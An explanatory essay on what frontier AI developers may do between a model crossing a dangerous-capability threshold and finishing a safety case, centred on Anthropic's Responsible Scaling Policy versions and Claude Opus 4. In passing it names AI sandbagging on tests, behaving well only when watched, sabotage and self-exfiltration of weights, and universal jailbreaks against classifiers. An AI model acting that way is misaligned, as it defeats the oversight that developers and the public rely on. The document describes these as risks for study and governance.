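# What AI developers may do between crossing a capability threshold and completing a safety case

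## Thresholds, safety cases and the time between them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which a policy or law requires stronger protection or a reasoned demonstration that the model is safe enough. Companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models began publishing such thresholds in September 2023, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, nine named conditions for halting a release, and eight named conditions for halting development.

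A threshold usually describes what a person could achieve with the model's help. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs robust safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The other dangers that the frameworks most often cover are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

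An if-then commitment ties a duty to a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In his example, X is the ability to coach a malicious actor well enough that an attempt to make and release a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It may keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy and enough computers run the model) only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor even store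 it.

Read literally, this commitment leaves no gap, because the protections must be in place as soon as the capability exists. Karnofsky acknowledges that this is difficult in practice and adds that a developer would probably have to pause further development once warning signs appear.

Someone must also show that the mitigations are good enough, and the tool for doing so is a safety case. The nuclear industry used safety cases decades before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The central claim, called the objective, states what "safe enough" means. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break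 the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, expert judgement, reports from people who tried to defeat the safeguards) supports those claims. The scope sets out who has access to the system, by what route and with which safeguards running, and which changes would call for a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe.

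The easiest safety case to write is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it do so. Developers usually support it with test results below every threshold. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can no longer use this argument and must instead argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will reliably refrain from harm. This new safety case is harder to write, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either argument. The interval runs from the first credible sign that a model has crossed a threshold to the approval of its new safety case.

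### Why the interval arises

Developers test on a schedule, and a model can change substantially between tests. Microsoft's framework calls for screening during pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after it, before deployment, and at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. A model may therefore cross a threshold weeks before the next test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the companies' policies, criticizes OpenAI's framework because it requires a halt only after a model has passed the Critical threshold, so a model with Critical abilities and inadequate safeguards could exist before it is detected. The paper proposes that OpenAI adopt a credible plan for pausing before such abilities appear.

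Test results seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over a hundred experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict what a model can do in real use. A model may also perform below its real ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. This uncertainty reflected the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models. Some developers build in a safety buffer, a margin between the test result that triggers action and the capability they fear. Others use precautionary treatment, applying a threshold's safeguards without deciding that the model has crossed it, as Anthropic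 did with Claude Opus 4.

A reassuring test result can also become outdated, because better prompts, further training on a narrow task, or software that gives the model new tools can draw more ability out of the same model. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has an expiry condition for the same reason. It allows for one year of expected gains from prompting and tools, plus a certain amount of extra training, after which the developer must prepare a new case. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its release, in which case the interval begins while the public is already using it.

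The developer also has to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, tighten access to the weights, and bring in people to attack these safeguards. It then has to fix whatever they break and have the fixes attacked too. Safeguards have been improving and attacks on them have been succeeding less often, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the success rate relatively high. The developer can finish the safety case only after this work, and then hands it to a reviewer, who passes it on to whoever makes the decision.

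### Where the interval starts and ends

Accounts of how long a developer took can differ widely even when every date is accurate, depending on which events mark the start and end. The start can be a warning result, such as a sudden rise in an automated test score, or the point when specialists have investigated and conclude that they cannot rule out a crossing. It can also be the determination, the developer's formal decision that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. The end can be when safeguards are running or when a reviewer approves the safety case that says they suffice, which may be much later.

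In a hypothetical timetable, a test score jumps on 1 March, specialists report on 15 March that they cannot rule out a crossing, and the company makes its determination on 10 April. New safeguards go live on 20 April, and the safety case passes review on 15 May. The interval is 10 days if measured from the determination to the new safeguards, but 75 days if measured from the jump in the test score to the approval of the safety case. If the company's policy attaches duties only to the determination, it imposes none during the 40 days before it.

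How a framework defines the end of this period matters just as much. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, the company halts further development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that specifying a safeguard does not prove that it is sufficient. As worded, the framework would also allow development to resume before the safeguards were running.

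### What a developer can do in the meantime

Between crossing a capability threshold and completing a safety case, a developer can continue training the model, deploy it internally for practical work, deploy it externally with interim safeguards, or pause. Developers commonly combine these options before a release, continuing to train the model and use it internally while withholding it from outside users.

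| Option | Theft of the model | Misuse | Unauthorised actions by the model | Further growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Open, and the weights become more valuable | Mainly by insiders | Open where training tasks involve tools | Open |
| Internal deployment | Open, including theft by insiders or by the model | By insiders, sometimes without safety filters | Open, with access to company code and systems | Indirect, if the model speeds up work on its successors |
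| External deployment with interim safeguards | Open | By anyone who gets past the safeguards | Open, in users' systems as well | Indirect, as users find better prompts and tools |
| Pause in training, use and release | Open while the weights exist | Only after theft or a breach of the pause | Closed while nobody runs the model | Closed for this model |

Even a complete pause does not remove the risk in the table's first column. METR notes that possessing a dangerous model is itself a risk if its weights are poorly protected, and Karnofsky's rule against storing such a model reflects the same concern. Most pauses are much narrower than the one in the table, so it is important to name the activity that stopped. Postponing a release addresses only misuse by the public. Halting all training also stops work on some safeguards, such as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, because that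 work is a kind of training.

Continued training makes every later decision more consequential, because the safety case has to cover a model that is still changing. Training can also be risky in itself. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results, the model often works with real tools, so it can take actions its developer never authorised before it is deployed in the ordinary sense. METR adds that some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only while it believes someone is watching, may be detectable and correctable only during training. This is a reason to have proper safeguards at this stage rather than treat training as a harmless waiting period.

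Internal deployment is the option least visible to outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues suspect that the usual period has become shorter, though companies often do not disclose it. An internal model may have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, and staff sometimes work with variants that lack the usual safety filters. They list sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse by insiders, and removal of the weights by a person or by the model as possible harms. They do not think internal deployment helps outside hackers much, since stealing an internal model is probably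 no easier than stealing a public one.

There is little public oversight of internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still found no standard procedure for reporting on such models, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observed that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external releases. Keeping a model in-house until its safety case is complete reduces the risk of misuse by the public, but it also gives the model its most privileged access at a time when hardly anyone outside the company can check on it.

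By contrast, external deployment exposes the model to many more people who might misuse it, and also to outside testers, auditors and critics. A developer can limit this exposure by releasing the model gradually, admitting only chosen partners, or keeping the model on its own servers and blocking whole categories of request. All these interim safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anyone with a copy can undo refusal training and run the model without the developer's filters, so a developer that publishes the weights during the interval gives up most of its means of correcting a mistake.

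### Starting the safety case early

Writing, testing and review take up much of the interval, so an obvious response is to start before any alarming capability appears. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case and start collecting documents for it when they plan a new training run. During training, developers can use the sketch to find gaps in the argument and identify which safeguards to build into the model. Some safeguards are only available early. For instance, developers must decide before pre-training whether to filter hazardous biology out of the training data. In nuclear power, where a licence can depend on the safety case, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts.

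Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in established safety engineering, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They criticise work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. On this view, a developer that starts its safety case after the threshold result has lost time and can no longer make the development choices that would have strengthened the argument.

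It is unclear how much time an early start saves, and neither paper gives a figure. Developers can analyze threats, structure the argument, appoint reviewers and do much of the engineering before the model exists, but testing the model, attacking its safeguards and reviewing the results must wait until it is finished. Careful preparation might therefore remove most of the drafting from the interval, but would still leave the testing and repair, which can repeat several times.

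The time saved by starting early also depends on drafting the right case. A developer that expects its next model to stay below the threshold will naturally prepare an inability argument, which loses its main support once the model crosses it. To shorten the interval, the developer must also prepare the harder case, for a model it does not yet have and may not expect. If nobody yet knows what evidence would support that case, as Buhl and colleagues feared for the most capable future systems, starting early reveals the problem sooner but does not solve it.

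## Anthropic's 2023–2025 policy and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2023) wrote its first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that the interval would begin before a model became dangerous. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. It groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication.

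Each level required containment measures, mainly security against theft of the weights, and deployment measures, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had to have the containment measures ready before training a model at that level and the deployment measures ready before deploying it, even inside the company.

### The 4x tests and the 6x buffer

To avoid overshooting a threshold between tests, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train the model without any improvement in technique, so a better training method counts as extra computing power. As a safety buffer, Anthropic aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute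 at which it expected real danger.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The sixfold buffer means the alarm should go off at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units does not set it off, and the next test is due at four times that, or 396 units. The alarm goes off at that test, when the model can still grow by a factor of 600/396, or about 1.5, before it becomes dangerous.

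That is the worst case. A model first tested at 50 units would face its next test at 200, with a threefold margin left. But the calculation depends on the estimated buffer of six. If the true buffer is *b*, the worst-case margin is *b*/4, so a true buffer of four leaves no margin. With a true buffer of three, the danger begins at 300 units, and in the worst case the model is already about a third past that point at the second test.

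The 1.5x margin also had to cover the testing period, since Anthropic planned to keep training while the tests ran. In a single run with constant hardware and methods, effective compute grows in proportion to time, so growing to 1.5 times the current level takes half as long as the run has already lasted. A run that was 40 days old would use up the margin in 20 days. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it aimed to finish a round of testing and reach a decision within about a month. The worst-case margin could therefore have run out before the results were in, and any gain from better prompts or tools would have used it up sooner.

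After an alarm, Anthropic would activate the next level's containment measures and continue training if it already had them ready. Otherwise, it would pause training and investigate whether the model was close to the next level. If it was, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level in the policy and installed its containment measures. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. It expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

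The investigation could also find that the test had been too cautious, in which case Anthropic would write a new one and resume training. Critics complained that this let the company move the line after a model had crossed it. The complaint has some force, although Anthropic first had to amend the policy, which required a board vote and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic also needed some way to correct the tests, because the sixfold figure was only an estimate.

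Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training or to delay release long after training. Budgeting for a pause in advance would give the company less reason to argue against one. During a pause or delay, its partners would keep the models they already had.

### The interim-measures clause

Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024 and dropped the sixfold buffer. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, Anthropic explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed. The fourfold rise in effective compute remained one of the triggers for a full assessment. The company extended the three-month interval to six months because frequent tests had been taking staff time away from better ones.

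Anthropic replaced the numerical margin with a burden of proof. Staff must show that a model is far enough below each threshold by mapping the likely threats, testing versions of the model without safety training, giving testers resources like those of a realistic attacker, and forecasting how much the results will improve before the next round of testing. If they can't show this, the company must apply the stronger protections as though the model had crossed the threshold, whereas in 2023 a test result triggered them. Anthropic no longer has to defend a number that it couldn't justify, but outsiders can't work out how close a model is to a threshold, as they could before.

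If a model needs ASL-3 protections that are not ready, Anthropic promises in the revised policy to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they are. The clause has the same wording in version 2.0 and in version 2.2, which came seven months later.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) may approve interim measures. They must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they don't need either body's consent. The measures must provide the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard they stand in for, while being faster or simpler to put in place.

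Anthropic's examples for a deployed model are blocking responses, switching to a less capable model for a particular subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Its security example is keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the ASL-3 standard. Such measures are faster to put in place but make the model less useful. For example, a developer can block every virology question without first building a filter that distinguishes vaccine researchers from weapon-makers, but it then turns the vaccine researchers away too. According to a footnote, Anthropic will choose the option that changes customers' experience least among those that meet the safety criteria.

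If interim measures can't reduce the risk adequately, Anthropic will withdraw the model from deployment, replace it with one below the capability threshold, and restore it only once the company can meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. If the failure is in security, the policy states that "we will delete model weights", which is firmer than the company's 2023 promise to consider deletion. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely, and they apply only once the company itself has concluded that it has no adequate interim measure.

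The clause also restricts training. While a model requires the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic hasn't met it, the company may not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as one with at least as much effective compute. To enforce this, staff compare each new model with the restricted one during pre-training. If the new model matches it, Anthropic pauses training until the security standard is in place and the company has established that it is sufficient.

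This rule is narrow in two ways. First, Anthropic may resume training once it meets the security standard, even if its safeguards against misuse are unfinished, because under the risks the policy considers, a model that nobody outside the company can use is dangerous mainly if someone steals it. Second, the prescribed check covers only pre-training. The clause doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which can also add a good deal of capability. A strict reader could argue that the rule forbids all further training, since any of it yields a model of "comparable or greater" capability, but Anthropic describes no procedure for detecting such training.

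### Could interim measures last indefinitely?

When Anthropic published version 2.0, one reader objected that the clause permitted more or less indefinite deployment of a model that needed ASL-3 protections. The clause has no deadline and no provision for what happens if the full standard proves impossible to build, so the company could in principle sell the model for years under measures it described as temporary. The same reader thought this slightly worse than the 2023 rule for a deployed model, which had at least required a detailed post-mortem and a change of policy in an emergency.

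The text partly answers this objection by requiring interim measures to give the same assurance as the full standard. If they do, the public is no worse protected however long they last, though customers put up with cruder blocking for longer. The objection therefore depends on who judges whether the assurance is the same, and on what evidence.

The policy requires much less documentation and review for interim measures than for permanent ones. Before it can rely on the full deployment standard, Anthropic must write a Safeguards Report, in effect a safety case, that addresses seven criteria. These include attacks by skilled testers, quick repair of any weakness, and monitoring against evidence specified in advance. Staff comment on the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it, and they must approve the safeguards again at least once a year.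 The clause on interim measures, which apply when the company has had the least opportunity to test its protections, requires none of these steps, only a plan and a judgement by two executives.

A crude measure may need less documentation. Showing that a model refuses an entire subject is easier than showing that it refuses only the dangerous part, and an isolated network is easier to inspect than a whole company's computer systems. If Anthropic used only crude measures, two executives might judge them reliably. But the clause does not limit the choice to crude measures, and the preference for measures that disturb customers least makes crude ones less likely to be chosen.

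The training rule gives the company a strong reason to finish the security work, because a frontier developer that may not train a model as capable as its last one will soon fall behind. Once that work is complete, the restriction lifts, and the misuse safeguards can remain provisional without affecting training. The objection is therefore weak for security but considerably stronger for misuse.

Critics also complained, less persuasively, that version 2.0 had moved the trigger from the results of specified tests to the judgement of a chief executive who has strong commercial reasons to release. The 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and under the later one the chief executive rules on a written case that staff have already made for treating the model as safe. He can reject their case, but the process doesn't have him clear a model without one. The interim-measures clause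 lacks this protection, because it lets the same two executives approve a substitute without such a case.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold at issue was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. To judge this, Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have money and up to a year, but start with no specialist knowledge.

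According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but had improved on some tasks that serve as proxies for weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not established by then that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

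Staff then tested Opus 4 throughout its training, including versions without safety training, and compiled every score any version had achieved. One internal team wrote up the results, a separate team criticised them, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and used tools better over many steps. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

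None of this settled whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. The proxy tasks cover only parts of a process that a novice might spend many months on and could fail at several points, so a good score on them doesn't show that the novice would complete the process. Anthropic says that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level of protection, and concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller advance released at the same time, could stay at ASL-2.

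#### Was the precaution voluntary?

Under its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it had shown that the model was far enough below the threshold or had put the ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, so it needed the protections to launch in May with that question unresolved. It could instead have delayed the launch and continued testing. Anthropic described its decision to use the protections as erring on the side of caution, and noted that its policy allows it to deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs, which makes the decision sound more optional than it was.

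The company therefore took its main precaution in the months beforehand, by building protections for a model whose abilities it didn't yet know. If it had waited for the test results, it would have had to either delay the launch or rely on the interim-measures clause. Because it could claim to meet the full standard, the launch did not test that clause.

#### What Anthropic installed

The deployment protections targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The experts Anthropic consulted believed a weapon-maker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on blocking long chains of assistance and accepted that someone might still extract a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

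The main barrier was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked dangerous material in real time. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed. Outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, a scheme Anthropic had already tried with the same classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. When someone found a jailbreak, the company planned to generate many variations of it and retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with legitimate scientific needs could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

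Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired after a limited time. Company computers could run only approved software. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out slowly would take a thief a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice and block the transfer.

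Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form the same month, argues that the deployment protections meet the standard. Anthropic therefore had a safety case for the safeguards at about the time of the launch. The public evidence for it is mixed. In a test with tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, Anthropic found that Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the new protections and 98.76% with them. When staff reran the biology requests with the protections on, the system blocked every harmful response. But these were simple single requests, and the standard concerns determined attackers who prepare elaborate ones. Such attackers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before the launch, and Anthropic reported that it had worked out remedies.

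Other parts of the implementation were still unfinished. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and still had to clear up exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, just within the 5 to 10% the policy had foreseen. The company wrote that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

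Anthropic had also changed the standard shortly before. Under version 2.2 of the policy, in force from 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against two groups: employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights, and employees whom a foreign state has compromised. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a developer that can redefine the standard just before it has to meet it can also shorten the interval between crossing a threshold and meeting the standard without improving its security.

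### Why precautionary treatment shortens the interval

Precautionary treatment lets a company install safeguards without first determining whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is the slowest step. In the hypothetical timetable given earlier, the interval lasted 75 days because the company waited for that determination before spending 10 days installing safeguards and 25 reviewing the safety case. If it treats the specialists' doubt on 15 March as sufficient, it can start installing safeguards that day and finish the review on 19 April, after 49 days. If it built the safeguards in advance and can switch them on when the specialists report, the interval shrinks to 39 days, with 14 for investigating the score and 25 for the review.

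The method works because a safety case for the safeguards doesn't depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer assumes that the model has the dangerous ability and argues that outsiders can't access it. If the model turns out to be less capable, the safeguards were unnecessary, but the argument holds. The developer must still show that the model is not dangerous enough to need the next level of safeguards, as Anthropic did when it ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4. This is usually easier than determining whether the model has crossed the nearer threshold, because the model is further from the higher one.

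The ASL-3 protections mainly burden users and Anthropic. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate work in biology, and they add to the computing needed for every answer. Anthropic could reverse its decision, because it kept the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If it had released a dangerous model under ASL-2, it could not have undone the harm once someone misused the model. This difference is the main argument for applying protections when a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold, and OpenAI later classified models on the same basis.

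However, a developer that has installed the protections as a precaution has little practical reason to finish investigating whether the model could have helped a novice to build a weapon, and the public may never learn the answer. That information would be useful to governments and to other developers, some of whom may be releasing similar models with weaker safeguards. Once Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard, its policy also no longer barred it from training comparable models, and it could continue towards the next threshold.

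At that next threshold, the method depends on having a higher standard to apply. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and undertook instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Opus 4 launched, Obsolete criticised the company for quietly abandoning the commitment. By then Anthropic had described a threshold above CBRN-3 for models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, which allowed it to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4. But it had not yet published what the ASL-4 protections would be, so it would have had no finished standard to apply if a later model had raised the same doubts one level higher.

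Under Anthropic's policy, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company would require a reasoned case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2025) determined that Opus 4 was below this threshold but wrote a pilot version of the safety case anyway, and had both an internal team and METR review it. The company stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and completed the report on 26 October, 67 days later. A real case might take less time, because nothing was waiting on the pilot and nobody had much reason to hurry, or it might take more, because its reviewers could refuse to approve it. Anthropic had not yet had to write a real case under this threshold when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

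## Anthropic's 2026 policy after the pause commitment was dropped

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold and so did not need the kind of safety case it had piloted for Opus 4. Anthropic added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed both the threshold and the duty to write the safety case.

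The rewrite also changed Anthropic's commitment on pausing. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this wording implied a pause whenever the measures weren't ready, and that the new version omits it. Anthropic then revised the policy four times in just over four months, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

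### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four capability thresholds. For each one, it describes separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, which amounts to a safety case. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not.

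| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Show the same for well-resourced attackers |
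| Sabotage by models that have harmful goals and extensive access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Show that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical development work, and test models' goals and behaviour systematically | Show that states, company insiders and the models themselves will not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |

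Anthropic's own plan is mostly to maintain existing protections, do research and report the results. The recommendations are much more demanding. For the second and fourth thresholds, they call for security roughly at level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had earlier presented this level as a future requirement for itself. They also stress that the company did not lower any existing protection.

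Anthropic details its plan in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The roadmap can therefore lead to useful work on the safeguards, but Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, and missing one doesn't delay any model.

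### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

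Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly protections or a pause. The judgement about Opus 4.6 was difficult enough that this incentive could have influenced it, although that doesn't show that it did. Removing the consequence makes an honest declaration easier, but it also means that the declaration does less to protect anyone.

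The pause commitment was always conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. In 2024, a footnote widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could weaken if its competitors' were worse, but under the 2026 version it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because the starting point then determines which protections it uses.

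Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it would face less scrutiny for reporting high risk and justifying release than for breaking a promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the pause was binding. Williams and Freund added that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the real problem is collective action.

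They became more positive after studying the policy closely. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate protections in time: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because using the exception would reward the company for arguing that it added little risk even when it added a lot.

This argument is persuasive against an open-ended pause, but Anthropic could also have promised a pause of limited length, or one that stopped a single activity. In the following months, it did both voluntarily, without waiting for its competitors. It can evidently tolerate some unilateral delay, although a few weeks or months are weak evidence of whether it could tolerate a year.

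### What can go ahead before a Risk Report

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports to explain publicly how dangerous its models are and why it continues to develop and deploy them. It publishes one every three to six months rather than with each model. A report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. These include, at a minimum, any model that does large-scale research without human involvement.

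Anthropic can train a model, deploy it internally and release it before finishing the next Risk Report. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, the analysis is due within 30 days. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so the model may have been in use for some time before the 30 days begin.

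Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after a report's coverage date. That report can appear 30 days later without mentioning the model, and the next one can take another six months. The model could be in use for about seven months before a full Risk Report covers it. The 30-day rule prevents this delay only if Anthropic determines that the model's risks are significantly greater.

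The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic made its internal deployment decisions and whether they still look reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the structure of a safety case. Its section on sabotage makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and discusses the argument's limitations. But Anthropic doesn't have to finish such an argument before it uses the model.

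Staff draft and criticise each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

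Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes it crosses the automated research threshold. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the two executives have already approved the report, although Anthropic says it will try to hold the outside review before the board's.

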